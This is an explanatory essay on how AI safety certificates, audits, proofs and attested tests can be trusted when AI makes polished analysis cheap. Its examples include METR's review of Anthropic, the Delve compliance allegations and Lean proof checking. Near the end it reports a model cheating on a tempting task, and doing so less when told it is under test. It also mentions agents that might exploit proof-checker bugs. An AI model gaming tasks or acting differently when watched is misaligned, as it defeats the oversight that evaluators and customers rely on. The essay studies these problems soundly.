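# Who can credibly certify that an AI system is safe when expert analysis is cheap

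## What an AI safety certificate claims and why people rely on experts

An AI safety certificate is a published statement by an assessor that a safety claim about an AI system is true, or that the company behind the system meets a standard. A safety claim is a statement that a given AI system, or the company running it, keeps a named risk below a stated level under stated conditions. "With its filters on, our model gives an untrained person no more help in making a nerve agent than a search engine does" qualifies because somebody could check it, while "Our model is safe" is too vague. The assessor is whoever does the checking, such as an audit firm, a testing laboratory or a government institute. A relying party is anyone who acts on the certificate without being able to check it, such as a hospital buying software, an investor, a regulator or a member of the public.

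Other industries have long worked this way. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. That may soon change. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The agreement grew out of a White House accord of 29 September, which leaves open who qualifies as an assessor and what independence requires, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter entry rules.

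### One certificate from end to end

Every certificate involves a standard or threshold, evidence, an assessor, a published statement and a party that relies on that statement. A dispute in autumn 2026 over Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concerns all five.

Anthropic tracks how much AI is speeding up its research and has set its own early-warning threshold for the risks that follow. In a public risk report in August, it described the speed-up as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was more hesitant in a confidential version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below double, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

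The assessor was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

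METR published its statement in two documents on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In effect, METR certified one claim and declined to certify another. The second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a disclosure that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

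The relying party here was a committee of the British House of Commons, whose chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused, citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of speeding up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. For now, the committee, like any customer, has only METR's conclusions, part of its reasoning and its reputation to go on.

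Any of the five links can fail on its own. A company may set a lax threshold, show the assessor a partial record, or pick an assessor who lacks the skill or courage to object. Readers can make mistakes too. Desai warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system if major risks fall outside the assessment's scope.

### Testing a model, auditing a company, certifying against a standard

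People use the terms "verification", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the differences matter to anyone relying on the result. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation. They define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party.

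Testing a model means running it through tasks and recording what it does. The UK's AI Security Institute does this for the government. In a written answer to an MP, Chris Elmore of the Foreign Office said that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before their deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Developers can refuse, and Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British testers in September, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A test result also applies only to the version tested. It doesn't show how well the company guards the model against theft, or what its staff do with models it never releases.

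An audit also covers those matters. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are a current example, although METR examined only one risk, not the whole company. Depth varies widely even with the same assessor and client. Two weeks earlier, METR had reviewed a different chapter of the same risk report, on the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state at the top that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reader who saw only "reviewed by METR" on both documents would not know how different the evidence was.

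Certifying against a standard means comparing an organisation with a published list of requirements. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international one that covers "AI management systems", the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Anthropic (2025) announced that it had obtained an accredited certificate, meaning one from a certifier whose competence a higher body has recognised. It called the certificate independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Schellman, Desai's firm, issued it, according to Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance*. Anthropic lists the certificate among its credentials on a help page for business customers and offers copies of the documents on request.

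A certificate of this kind covers how risk is managed. It does not limit how dangerous any particular model may be, and its scope can be narrow. The one that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained in November 2024 covers only four named services.

### The layperson's problem

All three activities end with somebody trusting a judgement they cannot make themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described this problem in *Experts* (2001), in a form that philosophers still debate. He imagines a novice facing two supposed experts who contradict each other, with no time or means to become an expert before deciding. Much of what the two assert is "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman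 lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to make a similar check on people whose expertise lies in reasoning.

The first is the arguments themselves. A novice can seldom judge the premises or how well they support the conclusion, but can sometimes follow how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some sign of who knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification and is wary of it, because fluency can make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses look better informed than they are.

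The next kind of evidence a novice can use is agreement among other experts, but ten experts do not always outweigh one. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers gives the novice no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

The third kind is credentials and ratings by "meta-experts". Goldman treats these as another form of agreement, because an authority awards a qualification to candidates who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. A credential is therefore about as reliable as the judgement of the body that grants it.

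Interests and biases come fourth, and are often the easiest for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. In that research, 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may simply fund studies of the drugs they expect to do well, so the gap does not prove that funding biased the analysis, but the sponsor's identity is still relevant evidence. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to spot.

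The last source of evidence is an expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best. He argues that a novice can check an expert's past answers because a statement can be esoteric at one time and plain to everyone later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can tell, without learning astronomy, that an expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. A novice can likewise judge a mechanic by whether the repairs work.

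Goldman concludes that there are some grounds for trust and plenty of room for doubt. A further reason for doubt is that using the five kinds of evidence well takes some expertise. For example, if two evaluators agree that a model is safe, a layperson who wants to know whether the second opinion adds anything would have to know that it matters whether both used the same test questions, and then find out whether they did.

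### How far a certificate should move a belief

Goldman backs up the point about the guru with some probability theory, and the same arithmetic works for certificates. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a certificate is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe:

likelihood ratio = P(certificate given safe) / P(certificate given unsafe)

A relying party can update its belief that a system is safe by writing it as odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio. Suppose it starts out 80% confident, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the assessor certifies safe systems with probability 0.9 and, by mistake, unsafe ones with probability 0.1. The ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so a certificate raises the odds to 36 to 1 and confidence to about 97%. Out of 100 such systems, 80 are safe and 72 of those get a certificate, as do 2 of the 20 unsafe ones. So 72 of the 74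 certified systems are safe.

In this example, refusing a certificate changes confidence in a system's safety more than granting one does. Only 8 of the 26 systems refused a certificate are safe, so a refusal lowers confidence that a system is safe from 80% to about 31%.

The ratio depends mostly on its denominator, the rate at which the assessor passes unsafe systems. If the assessor passes half of them, the ratio drops to 1.8 and a certificate raises confidence only to 88%. If the assessor passes unsafe systems as readily as safe ones, the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing from the certificate, however long the report behind it. Even in the good case, two of the 74 certified systems are unsafe. That might be tolerable for software that drafts marketing copy, but intolerable if "unsafe" means helping somebody start an epidemic.

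Once one assessor has certified a system, a second certificate multiplies the odds again, by the ratio of the probability that the second assessor would agree if the system is safe to the probability that they would agree if it is not. If the second assessor works independently and is just as good, the odds go to 324 to 1, or 99.7%. If the second assessor always copies the first, they will agree whether or not the system is safe, so the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 97%. Goldman shows that someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the time also adds nothing, if that 40% is the same whether the claim is true or false.

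### Why safety is harder to certify than most product qualities

Advanced AI systems differ from a product like a kettle in three ways. A kettle's faults turn up quickly because thousands of households use it, the kettle sold months after a laboratory test is the same as the one tested, and anyone can buy one and take it apart.

The harms that worry people most are rare, and some have never happened. Brundage and colleagues describe the risks as novel, potentially catastrophic and so poorly characterised that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether. When a fault is rare, the likelihood ratio for a clean test result is close to 1. For example, a test of a thousand runs will miss a fault that occurs once in ten thousand runs about nine times in ten, so a clean result is almost as probable for the faulty system as for a perfect one. The ratio is about 1.1, which raises an 80% belief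 that the system is safe to only 82%. Rarity also makes it hard for experts to build a track record because, as in Goldman's eclipse example, nobody can check a forecast until the event happens.

Developers change models and the software around them all the time, so an audit finding that was accurate when it was made may mislead within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues write. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An ISO 42001 certificate, by contrast, lasts three years with annual check-ups, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*. That schedule is defensible for management procedures, which change slowly, but much less so for conclusions a reader might draw about a particular model. Some newer schemes check more often. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC that includes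 retesting AI agents every quarter. There is also no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Much of the evidence about an AI system's safety is confidential, sometimes for good reason. Publishing the details of a model's safeguards would help people break them, and publishing how a company trains its models would help its competitors. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that the companies also hold much of the relevant technical expertise, in explaining why California's AI law has developers disclose their evidence and public bodies verify it. Someone who doubts a laboratory's safety test of a kettle can take the kettle to another laboratory, but a second evaluator that doubts METR's reading of Anthropic's data needs Anthropic's permission to see that data.

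Anyone relying on a certificate therefore has to ask what would stop an assessor from certifying an unsafe system. There are four main candidates. One is track record, meaning how accurate the assessor's past judgements proved or how the system has behaved. Another is independence, which means the developer does not control the assessor's selection, pay, access to evidence or publication. A third is adversarial review, in which someone who gains from finding the claim false examines it. The fourth is legal liability, which makes a wrong certificate expensive for whoever signed it.

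## What happens to trust when expert-sounding analysis becomes cheap

A convincing technical report used to take weeks of work by people who understood the system, so the existence of a report was some evidence that such people had examined the system. AI models can now write one in minutes, so readers can no longer infer much from its existence.

### Why difficulty made reports informative

The economist Michael Spence set out the logic in 1973, with education as the main example. An employer can't see how able an applicant is but can see a degree. If studying is harder for less able people, they may decide that a degree isn't worth the effort. A degree then reveals ability even if the course taught nothing useful. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning an action that reveals quality because imitating it isn't worthwhile for people who lack that quality.

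Safety reports fit the same model. Suppose a convincing report brings an AI developer extra sales and goodwill from regulators worth 10 units. A careful developer has already run the tests and kept the records, so producing the report costs it 4. A careless developer would have to invent consistent evidence and hire people who could make it look right, which would cost 14. The careful developer gains 6 by producing a report, while the careless one would lose 4 and so doesn't produce one. Anyone who sees a report can then conclude that a careful developer produced it, even if they don't understand the report.

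Now suppose AI tools cut the two costs to 1 and 2. The careful developer gains 9 and the careless one gains 8, so both produce reports, and readers can no longer tell the developers apart by their reports. Readers who notice this will value reports less, but both developers will keep producing them as long as a report is worth more than 2.

Readers could try to restore the old situation by demanding six times as much work. The cost would then be 6 for the careful developer and 12 for the careless one, and only the careful developer would do it. But this works only if extra work still costs the careless developer more. Once a model can write page sixty as easily for one developer as for the other, a report of any length fails to distinguish them, and readers just have more to read.

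Easily produced reports could also weaken safety certificates. In the earlier example, a certificate raised confidence in a system's safety from 80% to 97%. Suppose the assessor relies mainly on the developers' own documents, and polished AI-written documents raise the share of unsafe systems that pass from 10% to 60%. The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 1.5, and a certificate now raises confidence only to about 86%. Out of 100 systems, 72 safe ones and 12 unsafe ones get certificates, so one certified system in seven is unsafe, compared with one in 37 before. A refusal is also weaker evidence, lowering confidence to 50% instead of 31%. The 60% is only an assumption, and polished documents would be less likely to mislead an assessor who ran its own tests.

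### Fluency and competence

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish "interactional expertise", the ability to speak a field's language well enough to talk with its practitioners, from "contributory expertise", the ability to do the field's work. Interactional expertise has become easy to come by, but readers care about contributory expertise. Collins, who had spent decades studying gravitational-wave physicists, had only the first kind in their subject. In one test, he and a physicist from the field answered the same questions in writing, and expert judges could not reliably tell which of them was the physicist.

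Collins and Evans thought that people acquire this fluency by spending a long time among practitioners. That gave outsiders some protection, because a fluent speaker had at least spent years with people who would correct mistakes. Anyone can now get the same fluency from a chatbot in an afternoon.

In AI safety, someone with interactional expertise can write a plausible account of how a developer tested its model for dangerous biological knowledge. It takes contributory expertise to notice that the model declined to answer half the questions, so its low score may reflect refusals rather than ignorance. The best current models can do some of that work too, and an AI-written analysis may well be sound. But sound and unsound analyses read alike to a layperson, and whoever submits one may not know which it is. Goldman suggested watching whether an expert answers every objection, but that check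 is also weaker when a model can draft a plausible reply to anything.

### What happened to cover letters and scientific papers

The best evidence on how readers respond comes from other kinds of writing. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them, added a button that writes a cover letter tailored to the job. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it.

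Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, treated the launch as a natural experiment. They collected 5.8 million bids made between January and September 2023 for about 114,000 jobs in PHP programming and internet marketing, and scored how closely each letter's key words matched the job post. Freelancers who gained access to the button sent more closely tailored letters, and those who had tailored poorly before improved the most. As the differences between letters shrank, employers relied on the letters less. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that an employer starts with a bidder) fell by 52%. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired people with the same skills.

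Letters written without the button also lost value. Employers couldn't tell them from the others, so freelancers who still did the work themselves got less credit for it. A careful assessor whose report looks like everyone else's could expect the same. Some of the freelancers who didn't use the button may have used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier, so the button may not be the only cause of the drop in the correlation. Which tool was responsible matters little for how trust changes when writing takes less effort.

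Most freelancers sent the AI's draft with little or no change, but those who spent longer editing it still received more job offers. Employers also relied more on reputation scores, which summarise a freelancer's past work on the site and are harder to fake. The correlation between these scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in total interviewing, hiring, job completion or wages, but call this result preliminary.

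Employers may have chosen less well than before even though the totals stayed stable, because the same number of jobs may have gone to different people. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined this possibility using coding jobs on the same website. Before AI tools spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay for tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After the tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers would pay far less for it.

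Galdin and Silbert then built a version of Spence's model, fitted it to data from before the AI tools, and simulated the same market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The overall hiring rate fell by only 1.5%, so hiring could become much less merit-based even with the steady totals that Cui and colleagues observed. Reputation was a poor substitute for proposals, since it and the other characteristics that employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. These figures are rough guides at best, because the simulation assumes that written proposals become completely useless and relies on estimates of ability inferred from bids and effort.

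Price competition caused part of the damage. When employers could no longer recognise ability, they chose more on price, and less able freelancers won more of the work because they tended to have lower costs. Careful assessors presumably also cost more than careless ones, so they would lose work in the same way if clients could not tell them apart.

Scientific papers resemble safety reports more closely than cover letters do, because they are long, technical and reviewed by experts. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used word patterns in the abstracts to detect probable AI help, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. For preprints posted since 2023, they checked which had appeared in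 a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Scientists who adopted AI also posted an estimated 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository, so reviewers had more to read just as prose became a worse guide to quality. The study raises the possibility that editors will fall back on an author's pedigree and institution, much as employers on Freelancer.com did on reputation.

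Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak science. But the study does not establish cause, and authors with less to report may simply rely more on AI. The study's detector also almost certainly misses AI text that people have edited thoroughly, which matters because complex prose is a useful warning sign only if readers know that a model wrote it.

All three studies use data from 2023 and the first half of 2024, when models were far weaker than today's. Better models could make poor work harder to spot, or could improve the work itself. The settings also differ from AI certification. An employer on Freelancer.com sorts through about fifty bids for a small job, while a regulator with one safety report can question the people who wrote it. But the regulator may never find out whether the report was right, whereas the employer soon finds out whether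 the freelancer did the job.

### The Delve case

A 2026 dispute in the United States concerns certificates themselves. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain security certifications, most often SOC 2. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects data, and business customers often ask for one before they buy. Preparing for one usually takes months. Delve promised to do it in days with AI and quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*.

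In March 2026 DeepDelver, a pseudonymous Delve customer working with people at other client companies, published a long list of accusations based partly on leaked audit reports. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms then signed without checking. DeepDelver described accepting ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and said a client could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any of the work. The price quoted for a SOC 2 report fell from $15,000 to $6,000 once the client was seriously considering a competitor.

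*Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, published by WeMoral, a company that sells whistleblowing software, gives DeepDelver's counts for the allegations about the leaked reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 reportedly used the same text with a different company name and logo. Reportedly, 259 of them also contained the same typing error and the same string of random letters in place of test data.

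Delve denies the central charges. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it said that it only provides a platform that helps customers meet the requirements and does not issue compliance reports. In a second statement, Delve said that it does not fake evidence or sign audit reports, and that independent licensed firms issue them. The Tech reported that Delve's founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". One founder, Karun Kaushik, conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's summary of a TechCrunch article. The company offered free re-audits and removed some audit firms from its network. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

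The allegations have reached court through a lawsuit over a data theft. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program, and the recruitment company Mercor was among those affected. LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, two plaintiffs filed an amended complaint in a federal court in Texas on 5 April that named Delve as a defendant alongside Mercor and LiteLLM's maker, and alleged that Delve had fabricated at least 494 reports. That account, written while the first suits were arriving, notes that the allegations were unproven and no defendant had been found liable. WeMoral also mentions a Californian class action naming Delve, filed on 21 April, but Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes a suit filed in the same court that day without mentioning Delve. Even if the Texas plaintiffs prove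 that the certifications were worthless, they may struggle to link them to the theft, because the hackers used stolen publishing credentials and a genuine audit might not have prevented that.

The case is weak evidence about AI, since DeepDelver says the product contained almost none and relied on templates, but it is better evidence about how people use certificates. A company that receives a SOC 2 report from a supplier normally sees only that one, so it would have no reason to suspect that hundreds of others had identical text. Yet the companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the legal risk, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

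A language model would have removed the repeated wording that gave the alleged scheme away, because it can write 494 different reports as easily as one. The AICPA, the American accountants' body, runs a system in which firms review one another's work. After the leak, it told reviewers to flag identical risk assessments and tests across different clients, according to WeMoral. Reviewers checking for this would find nothing suspicious if a model had worded each report differently.

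### Has verification become the scarce input?

If analysis is cheap and checking it is not, checking should become the bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) develops this idea into an economic theory. In the theory, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying that the AI did it properly falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. Catalini and colleagues see early signs of this in the first popular uses of commercial AI, which were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds.

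They expect the gap to do harm because companies will find it profitable to use unverified work, keeping the gains while spreading the risks across society. They also warn that the supply of human checkers may shrink, because people learn to check work by first doing it as juniors, and AI is taking over those tasks, while senior experts are turning what they know into training data for their own replacements. They argue that having AI check AI creates false confidence when the two share blind spots. They expect value to move to what stays scarce: reliable facts to check against, cryptographic records of where information came from, and a willingness to insure outcomes.

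Some of the evidence supports this. When cover letters became easy to produce, employers put more weight on records of finished work. Faster drafting would not have saved METR much of the time it spent on interviews and internal data at Anthropic.

But checking is sometimes limited by access to evidence rather than by human time. METR had people inside Anthropic and had seen the evidence, but readers can't check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted much of it. More auditors would not change that. Where a computer can confirm a proof or rerun a test, checking can also become faster, and its cost can fall along with the cost of analysis.

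A more serious difficulty is that scarcity raises the price of verification only if buyers can recognise genuine verification. If DeepDelver is right, Delve's customers paid for a document that helped them close sales whether or not anyone had checked anything. Verification usually reaches the people who rely on it as a report, and reports are now easy to produce. Someone who cannot tell careful analysis from careless analysis will have the same trouble with audits. Honest auditors could then lose business to firms that sell reports without doing the checking, leaving verification underpriced even though it is scarce. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters, which would at least give buyers a reason to care whether the checking was real.

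### What stays expensive

Under Spence's model, a signal still works only if it is much harder or more expensive for a careless developer or assessor to produce than for a careful one, however well AI writes.

Access to facts can meet that condition. A model can analyse only the information it has. It cannot work out from public documents how many employees can copy a developer's most powerful model, or what an internal test found last month, so the assessor needs access to the developer's internal information. Granting access takes staff time and means giving up some secrecy. A company with something to hide also risks exposure, so a company's willingness to grant access is some evidence in its favour. A refusal is harder to interpret, because careful companies have secrets too. The reasons Anthropic gave for its redactions, for example, could apply whether or not the evidence is embarrassing.

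Real tests are expensive for a similar reason. To test the earlier claim about nerve agents, somebody has to recruit untrained people, give some the model and others a search engine, and see how far each group gets with a harmless substitute task. AI can help to design the trial and write it up, but the result depends on what the participants manage to do. A developer with a dangerous model is therefore much more likely to get an unwelcome result than one with a safe model. Inventing the results would be easy, and DeepDelver accuses Delve of giving customers fabricated evidence of tests. Readers need some proof that the trial took place, such as raw data or confirmation from an outsider who watched it.

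Holding signers accountable for errors can restore the difference in cost between careful and careless developers. In the earlier example, a report is worth 10 to either developer and costs the careful one 1 to produce and the careless one 2. Suppose that whoever signs a report also loses 100, in damages, a licence or future business, if it is exposed as wrong. If 2% of the careful developer's reports and 20% of the careless one's are wrong, and every error is exposed, the expected losses are 2 and 20. Total costs rise to 3 and 22, so only the careful developer signs. But when harms are rare, most errors go unexposed. If only one in ten is exposed, the expected losses fall to 0.2 and 2, total costs fall to 1.2 and 4, and both developers sign again.

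## Whether proofs, repeatable tests and AI reviewers can replace trusted experts

Easily produced analysis would do less harm if it were also easy to check. A hospital that could confirm a safety claim by running a program would not need to know who wrote the claim or who paid for it. Mathematicians came close to this in 2026 with software that checks proofs.

### What a proof checker settles

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release contained only source code for a program called Lean, with no paper to referee. The code runs to 17 million lines, which would take a person years to read. Yet a day later the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared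 library of definitions and theorems, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof, and Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a permitted rule, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory do this checking by hand, but there are so many steps that they generally leave it to a computer.

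With formal proofs, an author gains nothing from persuasive writing or a reputation. Mathematicians can't verify every result they use, so they have tended to rely on people they know and journals they trust. Formal proofs let them build on a result wherever it appeared, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

Lean's kernel only checks that the proof establishes the statement in the file, so somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what readers think it means. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the code mistakenly defined a prime as any odd number, Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe this as the point where Lean can accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

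Readers may also wrongly assume that the computer checked more than it did. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, described tests for such code and said that in many cases nobody had run them systematically. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the post's estimate that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

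The Riemann proof passed all four of the blog's tests. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

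Using several proof checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs, including in Lean's own checker, or kernel. Lean now comes with four extra kernels. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself, though not in the compiler that builds it. Another, con-ron, repeats the same algorithm in a different language, because the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a worry that AI agents might exploit a bug instead of finding the proof, but has not seen one try without being asked.

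Most readers still have to trust the experts who vetted the statement. That requires much less trust than accepting 17 million lines of argument, and any trained mathematician can repeat the check. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for overseeing advanced AI, in which machines check the argument and people check that the formal statement is the one they meant.

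### Writing down what "safe" means

Proof also works fairly well for ordinary software. In a 2026 talk titled *Lean*, de Moura described how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, in Lean. It also proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level, for inputs of up to about a gigabyte. Testing could not cover so many cases. But the proof does not show that the compressed file is any smaller, since a compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged would satisfy an equivalent theorem.

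*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems, using three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. The guarantee may be a proof or something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of failure.

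Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The specification might be that the patient's blood sugar stays above a dangerously low level on at least 99.999% of days. The world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, and the verifier would work out whether the AI's doses could violate the specification.

A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to prove safe, because nobody can yet write down what "safe" means for it. One earlier claim was that a model gives an untrained person no more help in making a nerve agent than a search engine does. Proving this would require a specification that defines "help" for every possible conversation and a world model that predicts what a reader would do with each answer. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means even though nobody has proved it, but people still disagree about what an AI should refuse to do.

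The world model can also be wrong, in which case a valid proof may provide little evidence about the real system. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, warns against inferring safety from accurate predictions alone. Errors can also arise in what the system observes and remembers, and in how it evaluates plans and carries them out.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer. The world model needs to describe only what is relevant to the specification, and it can be cautious by overstating the range of possible effects. The pump's model could assume that the patient might skip any meal. For the chatbot, though, equal caution might mean treating every answer about chemistry as a potential weapon, which would make the chatbot useless to a chemistry student.

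Researchers have since worked on making world models easier to verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model and also build a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. That would help with the world model, but people would still have to supply the specification. Other work focuses on software, where specifications are easier to write. The newsletter *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* covers tools that automate proofs about code.

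Proofs can probably help certifiers soonest with software. A developer might prove that the program guarding its model's weights (the numbers that define the model) never releases them without approval from two employees' accounts. An assessor could then rely on the proof for that point and concentrate on whether two approvals are enough and whether employees share passwords.

### Proving that a test took place

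Repeating the developer's tests is a fallback when proof isn't possible, but it is difficult because developers rarely share the weights of their best models and evaluators keep test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using trusted execution environments to get around these obstacles. These are sealed areas of a computer chip designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside.

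The developer and the auditor load the model, the test questions and the code that runs the test into the sealed area. The chip then runs the test and signs a record of the results, along with digital fingerprints of the model and the test. This record goes into a public registry. Neither side has to show the other its secrets, and customers can later check that the model answering them is the one recorded in the registry. A prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta has published.

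Attestation would make it much harder to invent test results, which DeepDelver accuses Delve of doing. It would also expose a developer that tested one model and sold another. Readers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer on these two points.

The signed record does not show that the test was any good. A developer could choose an easy test, or run twenty and register only the best result. A model might also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The work took a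 couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the results are right, a chip could truthfully attest to either rate for Fable 5.2, and a customer would still need to know which is closer to the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

### How well AI auditors find faults

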